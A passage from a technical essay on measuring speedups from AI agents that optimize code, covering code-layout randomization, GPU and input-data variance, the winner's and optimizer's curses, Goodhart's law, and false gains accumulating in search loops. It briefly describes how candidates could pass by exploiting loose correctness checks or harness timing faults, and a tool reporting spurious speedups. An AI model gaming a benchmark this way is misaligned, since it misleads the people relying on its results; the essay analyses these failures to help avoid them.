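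By default, Stabilizer moves the program's functions every 500 milliseconds. It puts a trap instruction at the start of each function. The next call to that function triggers the trap, and Stabilizer then copies the function to a random address and sends later calls there. It also inserts random gaps of up to 4,096 bytes between the stack areas of different functions, and changes the gaps at the same intervals. For heap allocations, it picks a random block from a pool of free blocks of the right size. It doesn't move heap data after allocation, because C programs may hold direct pointers to it.

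A run's total time is then the sum of the times it spent in many random layouts. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent quantities of similar size is close to normally distributed, as standard tests such as the t-test assume. Each run also samples new layouts, so the spread between runs, and any confidence interval calculated from it, includes the effect of layout. Curtsinger and Berger say that 30 layouts are typically enough, which takes 15 seconds at the default interval. A program that finishes in a few milliseconds would have only one code layout per run, so its times might not be normally distributed, though averaging over many runs would still cover many layouts.

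Curtsinger and Berger tested repeated layout randomization on 18 programs from SPEC CPU2006, with 30 runs each. Five programs had run times that clearly departed from a normal distribution when the layout was randomized only once per run, compared with two under repeated randomization. The tool slowed the median program by 6.7% and no program by 40% or more. Curtsinger and Berger argue that this overhead doesn't affect comparisons because it applies equally to both versions. That may not hold for every edit, because some of the overhead comes from extra work at each function call, and a candidate that makes fewer calls would avoid part of it.

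Their best-known finding concerns the same two optimization levels in LLVM, an open-source compiler project. Across the whole suite, they could not distinguish the effect of O3 over O2 from random noise (p = 0.26). On individual programs, though, O3 made a statistically significant difference in 9 of 18 cases, while chance alone would produce about one. Three of the nine were slowdowns. The suite-wide test was also not very sensitive, since even O2 over O1, which made a significant difference to 17 of the 18 programs, missed the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.09). The results support the claim that O3 gives no dependable benefit across programs, but they don't show that it has no effect.

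Stabilizer is now hard to use because Curtsinger and Berger no longer maintain it and it needs LLVM 3.1, from 2012. Rosbach's *Stabilizer* is a later version for LLVM 12. In that version, randomizing the heap and the link order seems to work, but randomizing code or the stack can crash the program.

Simpler tools now do part of its job. In LLVM's *RFC*, a proposal for a new linker option, a Google engineer reports that changes to generated code can affect performance at Google in unexpected ways, especially when the true difference is small. An existing option could shuffle a program's functions, but separating functions that normally sit together can itself slow the program. The engineer proposed keeping the order and inserting small random gaps, by default before about one section in 16. Engineers would build both versions several times with different gaps and average the differences. *ELF*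 (Collingbourne, 2024) added a version of this option to LLVM's linker.

LLVM's *run_benchmark.py*, which tests changes to the linker itself, shows how to use it. The script's example builds 16 variants of each version and times each version 512 times. It alternates between the old and new versions and uses a timing tool that also randomizes the environment size. The benchmark runner for the programming language Go randomizes the order of functions by default. A harness for compiled CPU programs could adopt either approach without Stabilizer, although neither moves code while the program runs.

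### Edits that only move code

Almost any edit an agent makes changes the program's layout. Deleting one instruction shifts the instructions after it, and adding a local variable changes the positions of others on the stack. Even adding code that never runs can change the layout. Victor Stinner, a developer of Python, compared the standard interpreter with two versions that differed only in unused code. One seemed slower than the original on most benchmarks, and the other seemed faster on most.

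Stinner ran into the problem while testing a new way for Python to call functions. The new method seemed faster in an ordinary build. He then rebuilt both versions with profile-guided optimization, in which the compiler uses data from a trial run to decide how to optimize and arrange the code. In these builds, the original averaged 962.7 milliseconds and the new version 961.1, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs. He concluded that the new method had no effect on performance.

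An agent in the same position would have kept the edit. Timing the same executable again on the same machine would not have corrected the mistake, because the memory layout would have been the same. *DeTRAP* (2024), which tests a security feature for RISC-V processors, reports run times that varied by less than 0.1% from one run to the next but changed by 1% or more when the memory layout changed. Using the variation between runs to estimate the timing error would have understated the error from layout by a factor of at least ten.

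The number of false gains depends on how sensitive the program is to layout. Suppose useless edits change the run time by random amounts with a standard deviation of 2%. About 7 in 100 would make the program at least 3% faster on that build, the gain measured for candidate 37. All seven would pass a second timing of the same build. Rebuilding both versions with several random layouts would show that most of them are false.

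### Faster machines and easier data

GPUs of the same model differ in speed. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (2022) measured more than 90% of the GPUs in five large computing centers. Within each center the GPUs were nominally identical, yet performance varied by 8% on average and by as much as 22%, and the slowest outliers took up to 1.5 times as long as the median GPU. *PAL* (2024) reports that these differences are consistent across days of the week and times of day, and that temperature and cooling explain only some of them. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) therefore treats measuring each GPU's speed as a one-time task.

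If a harness times the baseline on one GPU and a candidate on another, the candidate can look several percent faster or slower than it is, and repeating its run on the same GPU will reproduce the error. Sending each repetition to a random GPU turns this bias into noise. Timing both programs on the same GPU, as in a blocked experiment, removes most of the bias. *PAL* also notes that the differences between GPUs vary with the application, so some bias can remain. For example, a candidate that reads more data than the baseline would look worse on a GPU with slow memory.

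The values in the test data can also affect how fast a program runs. Switching a bit between 0 and 1 uses energy, so a chip draws more power when successive values differ in many bits. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, found that changing only the values in a fixed-size matrix multiplication on an Nvidia A100 could change the power by up to 67%. A GPU near its power limit has to lower its clock speed when the data makes it draw more power. Anthony, Bikshandi and colleagues (2026), in *ZYFA*, measured AMD's MI355X running at 2.34 GHz on constant values and at 1.91 to 1.97 GHz on random bits.

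Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, saw the effect in run times. Changing only the matrix values made multiplications of the same shape 16 to 39% faster in kernels that handle a group of matrices together, and up to 21% faster in ordinary kernels. They could not determine how much of the speedup came from power, clock speed or memory. Memory can contribute on some chips. *Stencil Computation at the Intersection of AI and HPC* (2026) found that an Intel B580 GPU ran much faster on arrays of zeros than on random data because it compresses data in memory, although the advantage disappeared over very long runs.

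Both programs need to run on the same data, and Tao and colleagues recommend loading identical weights wherever possible. But this doesn't guarantee a fair ranking, because the same data can affect each kernel's speed differently. Anthony and colleagues give an example from comparing their 8-bit attention kernel with AMD's standard one. On some real model inputs, AMD's kernel rounds more small probabilities to zero than theirs does. Computing with zeros switches fewer bits, so AMD's kernel runs at a higher clock speed but gives less accurate results. An agent's candidate could become faster in the same way if the correctness check tolerates the extra error. Test data that resembles real use at least makes the measured speed relevant, and Anthony and colleagues warn that speed on random inputs does not reliably predict speed on real ones.

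### When users run the lucky build

If a company ships the exact executable that measured 2% faster, its users may save that 2%, whatever the cause. If the code layout is the same every time they run the program, the layout's effect is part of the true run time, and a harness that averages over random layouts would underestimate how fast this executable is.

However, the executable fixes only some of the conditions that produced a lucky timing. The linker sets the relative positions of functions, but the user's system determines the environment size, the shared library versions and the processor. A layout that is best on one processor may not be best on another, as the perlbench results on two Intel processors show. A company that runs its software on many identical servers can reasonably count on more of the gain than one that sends it to customers.

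The gain from a lucky layout may also not last, because the next edit to the program or a new compiler version will probably change the layout. This matters more for an agent than for a company making a final release, because a search loop continues to edit the programs it keeps. A lucky layout is even less useful in reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for source code that it will later write into other programs, where the layout will be different.

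Developers can search for a fast layout directly. *DeTRAP* built each program in 100 layouts, with and without its security feature, and compared the fastest build of each version, so both had the same number of chances to get a fast layout. In the discussion of LLVM's padding option, one participant suggested applying a layout optimizer such as BOLT to both versions before comparing them. Another replied that such tools do not account for every effect in the processor, so small shifts might still change the result. Either approach suits a team that optimizes the layout of every release, because it compares the programs as users will run them.

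An engineer choosing which of two finished executables to install should time them on the machines that will run them. To decide whether to keep an edit in the source code or reward it in training, she needs its average effect over many layouts. If candidate 37 is 3% faster in the original build but no faster on average over 20 random layouts, she could ship that build, but the timings give her no reason to keep or reward the edit itself.

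## The winner's curse when the fastest measurement is kept

Suppose an agent writes 100 versions of a routine, none faster than the original. The harness times each version once, with a random error whose standard deviation is 3%, and the agent keeps the version with the lowest time. On average, that version will look 7.5% faster than the original. This is the winner's curse, in which the option with the best noisy score tends to be worse than its score suggests.

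### How much luck alone can produce

Suppose the timing errors of the N candidates are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation *s*. If all the candidates are equally fast, the winner is simply the one with the most favorable error. Its expected apparent gain is $s\,e_N$, where $e_N$ is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution:

$$e_N = N\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx$$

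Here $\varphi(x)$ is the probability density of a draw at *x*, and $\Phi(x)^{N-1}$ is the probability that all the other draws fall below it. The factor of N is there because any candidate could be the winner. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives a more general form of this integral. The expression is about 1.54 for 10 candidates, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. For a quick calculation, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives $(0.2069 \ln \ln N + 0.942)^4$, which agrees with these values to within about 0.01.

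The expected largest timing error keeps growing, though slowly, as evaluations are added. In a search as large as TTT-Discover's, with 25,600 evaluations, it would be about 4.1 standard deviations. With 3% noise, the best single reading would show a gain of about 12% even if every program were equally fast.

This makes it hard to compare agents that tried different numbers of candidates. If two agents produce only useless edits, the one that tries 10 will report an average gain of 4.6% and the one that tries 1,000 will report 9.7%. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found the same problem in comparisons of language-model systems, where each system's best score came from the data used to choose it. It concludes that such a comparison partly measures "who searched harder".

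The calculation assumes independent errors. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the expected maximum is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, because the shared part of the error moves all the candidates together. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) found that 105 to 111 prompts scored on the same test questions behaved like only 1.5 to 3.5 independent draws. Correlation probably reduces the winner's curse less for timing. The same questions tend to inflate the scores of similar prompts, but much timing noise comes from the machine, so two nearly identical programs can have unrelated errors.

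### When some candidates really are faster

Now let the candidates differ in true speed, with standard deviation *t*. Write *x* for a candidate's measured gain over the average candidate, and *g* for its true gain over that average. If both the true gains and the errors are normal and independent, then

$$\mathbb{E}[g \mid x] = \frac{t^2}{t^2+s^2}\,x$$

The measured gains have variance $t^2+s^2$, of which $t^2$ comes from real differences, so on average a fraction $t^2/(t^2+s^2)$ of any candidate's measured gain is real. This applies to the winner too, because the other candidates' readings contain no information about its error. Multiplying measured gains by this fraction pulls the estimates toward the average, which is called shrinkage.

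The readings have standard deviation $\sqrt{t^2+s^2}$, so the winner's expected apparent and true gains are

$$e_N\sqrt{t^2+s^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad e_N\,\frac{t^2}{\sqrt{t^2+s^2}}$$

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives an equivalent result and points out that animal and plant breeders have long used it. In the breeders' version, the next generation's improvement equals the selected parents' measured advantage multiplied by heritability, the share of the variation that offspring inherit.

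With real differences of 1% and noise of 3% per run, only a tenth of the variance is real:

| Candidates | Runs of each | Apparent gain of winner | True gain of winner |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 1 | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10.3% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 100 | 2.6% | 2.4% |

Selecting the fastest of 100 single timings still helps, since the winner has an expected true gain of 0.8%, compared with zero for a candidate picked at random. But the truly fastest of the 100 is 2.5% faster than average, so single timings capture only about a third of the available gain. Trying ten times as many candidates adds 2.4 percentage points to the apparent gain but only 0.2 to the true gain. Nine independent runs of each candidate reduce the noise from 3% to 1%, which more than doubles the true gain and cuts the apparent gain by more than half.

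An apparent gain of 7.9% can also be mostly real. If the real differences had a standard deviation of 3% and the noise 1%, the fastest of 100 candidates would show the same 7.9% gain, and 7.1 percentage points of it would be real. The size of the gain alone therefore can't show whether it is mostly luck.

The gains in the table are relative to the average candidate, which may well be slower than the baseline. Suppose the agent's edits slow the program by 2% on average. With 100 candidates, each timed once, the winner would appear 5.9% faster than the baseline but would really be about 1.2% slower. It would still be better than a random pick, but the user would be better off with the original program.

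Related experiments have found drops of this kind. In *Feedback Over Form* (2026), researchers used evolutionary search to find good ways to chain small language models together to write code. Scores from single evaluations fell by 5 to 7% when the researchers replaced them with averages of five, and the strongest design did not come from the search run with the highest score. In one task from the study of prompt selection, the best of 100 prompts scored 8.8 percentage points higher on 100 test questions than its true accuracy. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the top scores on language-model leaderboards.

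Repetition does not help with measurement bias. If the bias differs from candidate to candidate with standard deviation *u*, and the harness runs each candidate *M* times in one setup, the real share of the variance is

$$\frac{t^2}{t^2+u^2+s^2/M}$$

If *u* is 2%, the layout effect assumed earlier for edits that only move code, then with nine runs of each of 100 candidates, the winner appears 6.1% faster but is really 1.0% faster. With unlimited runs, it appears 5.6% faster and is really 1.1% faster. Timing the winner again in the same setup would still show a gain of about 5%, so it would not expose the problem. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) states more generally that when biases differ between options, the winner is selected on bias as well as on noise.

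### Oil leases and the optimizer's curse

The idea of the winner's curse comes from auctions. In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, wrote about why drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico had earned less than the buyers intended. Thaler explains their argument in *The Winner's Curse* (1988). Suppose a tract of seabed is worth the same to every company, and each company's experts estimate its value without bias. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so the winner has usually overestimated the tract's value.

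Thaler describes an experiment in which business students bid for jars of coins and other objects, each worth $8. The students guessed low, at $5.13 on average, but the average winning bid over 48 auctions was $10.01, so the winners overpaid by about $2 on average.

Evidence from real oil leases is less clear. Thaler cites one analysis of 1,223 Gulf leases that found an average loss of $192,128 per lease. Another, using different assumptions about interest rates and prices, found that the companies made a profit, though 12 of 18 bidders would have earned more with lower bids. *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* notes that economists have often hotly debated whether the curse exists. That debate is about how companies behave, not about the engineers' statistical claim, which *On Competitive Bidding* supports with a formal model and finds to hold much more generally. A company that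 understands the problem can bid below its estimate, but a harness that reports its best reading as the speedup makes no such correction.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) extended the argument to a decision maker with no rivals. Anyone who estimates the value of several options and picks the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. In the paper's simplest example, quoted in the entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, each estimate has a standard deviation of 1, and the highest estimate averages 0.85. In a 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler replaced some of the paper's other simulated figures but kept the conclusion that disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart.

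Their remedy is Bayesian, and *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* also presents it. The decision maker starts with a prior distribution for the true values, updates it with each estimate, and ranks the options by the resulting averages. With normal errors, this gives the shrinkage formula above. If all the candidates are equally noisy, shrinkage leaves their order unchanged and corrects only the size of the claimed gain.

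The formula requires *t*, which is not known in advance. Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as did a similar paper a year later, according to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026). Hierarchical methods estimate the spread of the true values from the options being compared. A simple version subtracts the noise variance, known from repeated runs, from the variance of the candidates' scores. In the main example, that is 10 − 9 = 1, in squared percentage points. With 100 candidates timed once each, the observed variance has a standard error of about 1.4, so the data could not rule out that all the candidates are equally fast. With nine runs each, the estimate would still be 1, but with a standard error of about 0.3.

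### A mild form of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *New paper* (2018), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, divides it into four forms. In the regressional form, the measure equals the true goal plus noise, so selecting for the measure also selects for noise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies learned rewards for language models, expresses this form with the same shrinkage fraction. It adds that, if this were the only form present, a higher measured reward would always mean a higher true reward on average.

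*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that this isn't really Goodhart's law, because the measure is no worse at the top of the range than it was before. That is true of the shrinkage fraction, which is the same for every reading, but the correlation between measured and true gains is lower among the leaders. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that with normal errors this correlation approaches zero as selection gets stricter, though extremely slowly. In the main example with single timings, it is 0.32 among all candidates and about 0.10 among the top 1%, so the readings that identified a leading group are almost useless for choosing within it.

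*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the regressional form apparently the easiest to beat, since a Bayesian estimate already allows for the noise. But this relies on the error being unrelated to the true gain. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. If the covariance between true gain and error is *c*, the real fraction of a high score becomes

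$$\frac{t^2+c}{t^2+s^2+2c}$$

They assume that true values vary more than errors do, which keeps the fraction positive. In timing, the errors may vary more. If an agent tunes its kernels to the exact array size in the test, or to data that happens to be in the cache, in ways that make them slower in ordinary use, the kernels with the most favorable errors would tend to be slower. With *t* at 1%, *s* at 3% and a correlation of −0.5, the winner of 100 would appear 6.6% faster than the average candidate but would actually be 0.5% slower.

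### Candidates with noisier times

Candidates are rarely equally noisy, and the noisier ones are selected too often. If 100 programs are equally fast, but 90 have timing errors of 1% and ten have errors of 5%, the lowest single reading will come from one of the noisy ten about 97% of the time.

*Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of agents that optimize whole applications, shows how much timing noise can differ between programs. In one repeated evaluation, the baseline's typical coefficient of variation across nine timings was 3.48%, while one optimized program's was 34.06%. Nine evaluations of the unchanged program gave speedups between 0.982 and 1.017, but this error of about 2% applies only to the slower original. Optimization itself can add noise, because shorter runs are harder to time.

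Shrinkage corrects for this by giving each candidate its own *s*. Suppose the true differences have a standard deviation of 1%. A candidate that measures 6% faster with an error of 5% has an expected true gain of 0.2%, while one that measures 3% faster with an error of 1% has an expected true gain of 1.5%, so the second is the better choice. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) discusses how shrinkage can change which option wins, as well as its expected gain, when the noise is unequal.

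Codeflash, a tool that optimizes code and submits the changes as pull requests for review, timed code by taking the minimum over repeated runs, which favors a rare fast run. It then compared the resulting gain with a fixed threshold of 5 or 15%. In April 2026, the developer mashraf-222 reported in *use median timing and variance-aware noise floor to reduce benchmark false positives* that the tool had claimed speedups of 7 to 151% for edits that provably did nothing. Four of these edits only added unused fields to a Java library.

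The proposed fix uses the median instead and raises the threshold to the baseline's coefficient of variation when that is higher. The first version calculated the variation across all test cases. Tests take different amounts of time, so this raised the threshold so high that it rejected real twofold speedups. A revision calculates the variation within each test case and caps the threshold at 30%.

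The median should remove many of the false gains, but the new threshold is still fairly weak. If the baseline and a useless edit each have nine independent, equally noisy runs, the edit would pass a threshold of one coefficient of variation about 4% of the time. The threshold does not rise with the number of candidates or account for a candidate's own noise, which was ten times the baseline's in the *Accelerate Bench* example. While the pull request was open, Codeflash's bot suggested a 10% speedup to the function that decides whether speedups are real. The gain may be genuine, but the bot was still reporting the "best of 24 runs", which fell from 37.5 to 34.0 microseconds.

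### Slow baselines and averaged ratios

The baseline's timing error affects every speedup calculated from it. Suppose the harness times the baseline and 64 candidates once each, and all 65 programs are equally fast and equally noisy. Each is equally likely to have the lowest time, so the chance that at least one candidate appears faster than the baseline is 64/65, or 98%, for any distribution of noise.

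That calculation matters for studies that count any speedup above 1 as a success. In *Surprisal-Guided Selection*, Barnes (2026) generated 64 kernels for each of 20 KernelBench tasks and timed each kernel in 5 trials instead of the benchmark's usual 50. On 18 tasks, at least one correct kernel measured faster than the baseline. Noise cannot explain the largest gains, since the fastest kernels in the main group of five tasks averaged a speedup of 226.9, but it could explain some of the smaller ones. On 11 tasks where the model wrote nearly the same program each time, the selected kernels had speedups from 1.00 to 1.22. Noise did not produce an apparent speedup on every task, since on one task all 64 kernels were correct and none counted as faster. Barnes also timed the selected kernels again and found consistent rankings, but acknowledges that the full 50 trials could change them.

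A harness could instead time a fresh baseline next to every candidate. One slow baseline reading would affect only one speedup, but the baseline's errors would influence the ranking. If the two errors in each pair are independent, the noise in a single comparison would rise from 3% to 4.2%. In the main example, the winner's apparent gain would rise from 7.9% to 10.9%, and its true gain would fall from 0.8% to 0.6%. A fresh baseline improves the ranking only if the two runs share enough of their error for it to cancel. *Accelerate Bench* concludes that small rewards depend on a fixed reference that the evaluator itself measures.

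The way a harness averages also matters. Averaging speedups instead of their logarithms inflates them, by an amount that depends on the noise. For a baseline time $T_0$ and a candidate time *T* with coefficient of variation *c*,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{T_0}{T}\right] \approx \frac{T_0}{\mathbb{E}[T]}\,(1+c^2)$$

At a coefficient of variation of 3%, the error is 0.1%. At 34%, a candidate with the same mean run time as the baseline would have an average speedup of about 1.12, and more runs would not reduce the error. The noisiest candidates therefore get an advantage on top of their better chance of a lucky reading. Averaging the run times before dividing nearly removes this error, given enough runs.

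### Rare but very large errors

Everything so far has assumed that very large errors are extremely rare, as they are under a normal distribution. With heavy-tailed errors, which produce extreme values much more often, searching harder can stop helping altogether. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this for a score that is the sum of a true value and an error. As the threshold for selection rises without limit, the average true value of the options that score above it falls back to the average for all options, so selection gains nothing.

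Their theorem mainly requires that the error be independent of the true value, that the error be subexponential, and that extreme true values be much rarer than extreme errors. Subexponential roughly means that a large sum of two errors usually comes from one huge error instead of two moderate ones. Under these conditions, an option with a very high score is almost always an ordinary one with a huge error. If the errors instead have sufficiently light tails, as normally distributed errors do, and the true values have no upper limit, Kwa and colleagues prove that the true value of the selected options keeps rising.

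The effect can appear in searches of realistic size. In the earlier example, true differences were 1% and noise was 3%. If one timing in 1,000 also fails and produces a false speedup of random size between 2 and 100, a search of 100 candidates has a 10% chance of including a failed timing, which would almost certainly win. The winner's average true gain is then 0.5% with 10 candidates, 0.7% with 100, 0.4% with 1,000 and almost zero with 10,000. El-Mhamdi and Hoang reach a similar conclusion for errors that follow a power law, a particularly heavy-tailed distribution. They suggest that even when the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14% of options can be counterproductive.

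Most large timing errors are delays, and a delayed candidate doesn't win. But a delay to the baseline makes a candidate look faster, so if each candidate gets a fresh baseline measurement, the search will tend to pick the one whose baseline had the longest delay. Harness faults are also a likely source of huge false gains. For example, if a candidate makes the harness read the clock before the GPU has finished, its measured time may have little to do with its speed.

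True speedups can also have heavy tails, and then the theorem's third condition may fail. Early in a search, a candidate may really be 18 or 30 times faster than the baseline, so an extreme reading has a fair chance of being real. Once the easy improvements are gone and most edits change the run time by 1 or 2%, an extreme reading is much more likely to be an error.

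## How search loops accumulate false improvements

A search loop picks a winner hundreds of times, and each winner becomes the starting point for the next edit. AutoKernel and the loop in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) try one change at a time, compare the result with the current version's, and keep or revert the change. *GPU Kernel Optimization Beyond Full Builds* (2025) describes a variant that times several candidates per round and makes the fastest one the next baseline.

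To compare each new candidate with the incumbent, the harness can either time the incumbent again alongside the candidate or reuse the time it stored when it accepted the incumbent. These two rules produce very different false gains.

### Fifty edits that change nothing

In a hypothetical example, a program runs in about 10 milliseconds, and none of 50 edits changes its speed. Each timing measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation σ of 2%.

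Under the first rule, the harness re-times the incumbent at each step, keeps the edit if the candidate's reading is lower, and records the difference as a gain. The difference *D* between two readings has a standard deviation of √2 σ, or 2.8%. Half the differences favor the candidate, and the loop counts those and ignores the rest. The average gain it records per edit is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(D,0)] = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.56\,\sigma$$

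or 1.13%. Over 50 edits the loop keeps about 25, and the recorded log gains add up to 56%. Multiplied together as speedups, they come to $e^{0.564}$, or about 1.76, for a program that is exactly as fast as it was at the start.

Under the second rule, a candidate has to beat the incumbent's stored reading. After 50 edits the stored reading is the best of 51, counting the baseline's, so its expected error is the expected maximum of 51 draws:

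$$\sigma\,e_{51} \approx 2\% \times 2.25 = 4.5\%$$

The reported speedup stops near 1.05. The loop also keeps far fewer edits, about 3.5 on average, because the *n*th reading is the best so far with probability 1/*n*.

A two-edit example shows how re-timing the incumbent can inflate the recorded gain. The baseline reads 10.10 milliseconds and the first candidate 9.90, a gain of 2.0%. If the loop stores the 9.90 and the second candidate reads 9.85, the second gain is 0.5%, and the total is the difference between the first and last readings. If the loop instead re-times the first candidate, now the incumbent, the lucky error is gone and it reads, say, 10.05. The second candidate's 9.85 then counts as another 2.0%. The loop counted the first candidate's lucky error as progress and never subtracted it after re-timing removed it.

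The gap widens with more edits. After 400 edits, roughly as many as AutoKernel tries overnight, the stored record would be 5.9% too good, while the multiplied gains would come to a 91-fold speedup. That speedup would be implausible, and timing the finished program against the original would disprove it, but the log would still list about 200 false improvements.

Both errors are proportional to the noise, so they can be small on a quiet machine. *KernelShift* (2026), a benchmark of kernel-writing agents, reports that re-timing the same code on one of Amazon's server processors changed the result by only 0.2%. At that noise level, the two totals after 50 edits would be 5.6% and 0.45%. Repeated runs of the same agent varied by 4.5%, so most of the variation in that benchmark came from the agent.

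### What each rule lets in and keeps out

The smaller false claim has a cost. Once the stored score is 4.5% too good, a real improvement has to overcome that luck as well. With the same 2% noise, the chances of keeping the next edit are:

| True effect of the edit | Incumbent re-timed | Stored score, 4.5% too good |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% slower | 24% | 0.06% |
| 1% slower | 36% | 0.3% |
| None | 50% | 1.2% |
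| 1% faster | 64% | 4% |
| 2% faster | 76% | 11% |
| 5% faster | 96% | 60% |

Comparing edits against a stored score keeps bad edits out of the program, but it also rejects most good edits whose gains are smaller than the error in that score. AutoKernel stores its best score and moves to another kernel after five reverts in a row. With the incumbent in this table, it would abandon the kernel 57% of the time even if each of the next five edits made a real gain of 2%, and its 1% margin makes that more likely.

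Re-timing gives small improvements a fair chance of being accepted, but it also lets in harmful edits. If every edit slows the program by 1%, a loop that re-times keeps about 18 of 50. The program then takes about 20% longer to run, but multiplying the measured gains gives an apparent speedup of 1.42. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* proves a more general result: when all proposals are equally harmful and each comparison uses fresh measurements, true performance falls steadily while every accepted change is measured as a gain. The assumption that all proposals are equally harmful is extreme, but the paper's experiments, in which language models rewrote their own instructions, came fairly close to it. After the first rewrite, only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the incumbent.

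Re-timing the incumbent also fails to remove luck that comes from the setup, such as a favorable memory layout. The search can then reject real improvements, much as it can when it stores a lucky score.

### What evolutionary optimization adds

Researchers in evolutionary computation have studied this problem for decades, because their algorithms also mutate a solution, score it and keep the better one. Most of their theory assumes that the algorithm rescores the parent at every comparison, so that one lucky score can't do lasting harm. Antipov and Doerr (2024) proved in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* that, on one standard problem, rescoring the parent makes the algorithm much less robust to noise.

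The problem is LeadingOnes, in which a solution is a string of *n* bits and its score is the number of ones before the first zero. The algorithm keeps one parent, flips one random bit, and keeps the result if it scores at least as well. With probability *q*, the scoring step sees a string with one random bit flipped. If the algorithm stores the parent's score, the expected number of steps to find the all-ones string and score it correctly is at most

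$$n^2\cdot\frac{1+q}{(1-q)^2}$$

plus a term that doesn't depend on *n*, for any *q* below 1. With 100 bits and half of all scores disturbed, the bound is about 60,000 steps, compared with 10,000 without noise. An earlier result by Sudholt shows that an algorithm that re-scores the parent needs more than polynomial time once the error rate is well above $(\log n)/n^2$, which for 100 bits is about one evaluation in 2,000.

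Antipov and Doerr also ran both versions 128 times at each of several sizes, with noise that flipped an average of one bit per evaluation, which is more than their theorem covers. At 512 bits, the version that re-scored the parent got less than a tenth of the way to the optimum on average before reaching its time limit. The version with stored scores found the optimum in nearly every run.

They attribute the result to the kinds of mistake each rule allows. Re-scoring can make a good parent look bad for one step, and a worse mutation then replaces it, because almost every mutation near the optimum is worse than the parent. A stored score that is too high does less harm, because a solution whose true score is that high is usually only one or two mutations away.

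That last condition often fails for run time. If a kernel is already close to the hardware's limit, its stored time may be one that no correct program can match, which leaves the loop permanently stuck. The noise also differs, since LeadingOnes scores are whole numbers that are often exactly right, while every timing has some error. The theorem is good evidence against re-timing as an automatic remedy, but it doesn't establish that storing scores is better for kernels.

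*Verifier Noise Is a Temperature* (Li, 2026) compares the rules under continuous noise. In its simulation, program quality and the error in a single score each have a standard deviation of 1. An edited program keeps 90% of its parent's distance from the average and adds a random change, so most edits to a very good program make it worse. After 8,192 evaluations, the loop with stored scores had reached a true quality of 3.52, compared with 2.69 for the best of 8,192 independent samples, while the loop that re-scored its incumbent was stuck at 1.14. However, the stored scores overstated the incumbent's quality by an average of 3.62, the largest overstatement of the three methods. With only 32 evaluations, independent sampling did better than both loops.

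The re-scoring loop levels off because it eventually loses as much through bad edits as it gains through good ones. For small edits, and if the quality of programs produced by unselected editing is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma_0$, Li shows that the loop settles above their average by

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}}\,\frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma}$$

If both standard deviations are 2%, the predicted level is 2.3%, however long the search runs. Averaging four readings per program halves the noise and doubles the predicted level to 4.5%. The derivation also assumes that editing is statistically reversible, which isn't generally true of language models. When Claude models wrote heuristics for packing items into bins, scoring on more test cases usually led to better programs. But loops that edited the previous program mostly fell short of the predicted levels, and loops that rewrote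 it mostly exceeded them.

An exploratory run on the same task compared the two rules. With one test case per score, the stored score overstated the final program's quality by about three times the benefit of using 64 test cases. Neither rule produced clearly better programs for the same number of evaluations. Li suggests that re-scoring did better here than in the simulation because it tested parent and child on the same cases, so the difficulty of the cases canceled out. Re-timing has a similar advantage if it runs both programs close together in time and they share the same disturbance.

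Resampling, or averaging several readings of each program, helps under either rule but uses up evaluations. *Feedback Over Form* recommends three to five readings per candidate for evolutionary search. The alternative is a larger population. *Analysing the Robustness of Evolutionary Algorithms to Noise* (2018) reviews results showing that keeping many parents can greatly improve robustness, since one bad comparison removes only one of them. It also cites a simple algorithm that keeps many parents but fails under extreme normally distributed noise. *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (2024) proves that generating a moderate number of offspring from one parent gives strong protection without increasing the run time, again for noise that flips bits. With timing noise, more offspring per round also make the winning reading luckier, so a search that adds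 candidates without taking more readings of each may not get the same benefit.

### Acceptance rules in automated search

Requiring a small minimum gain does little to prevent false improvements when comparisons are noisy. In the example with 50 useless edits and a re-timed incumbent, a margin of 1% lowers the total false improvement from 56% to 53%, and a margin of 3% lowers it to 32%. A margin of 4.7%, which only 5% of useless edits would pass, still leaves 15% because the few that pass have large timing errors.

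The right margin depends on how good the edits usually are. For a single candidate with independent noise, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* gives the margin that maximizes the expected true gain of one step:

$$\tau^* = -\mu\,\frac{e^2}{s^2}$$

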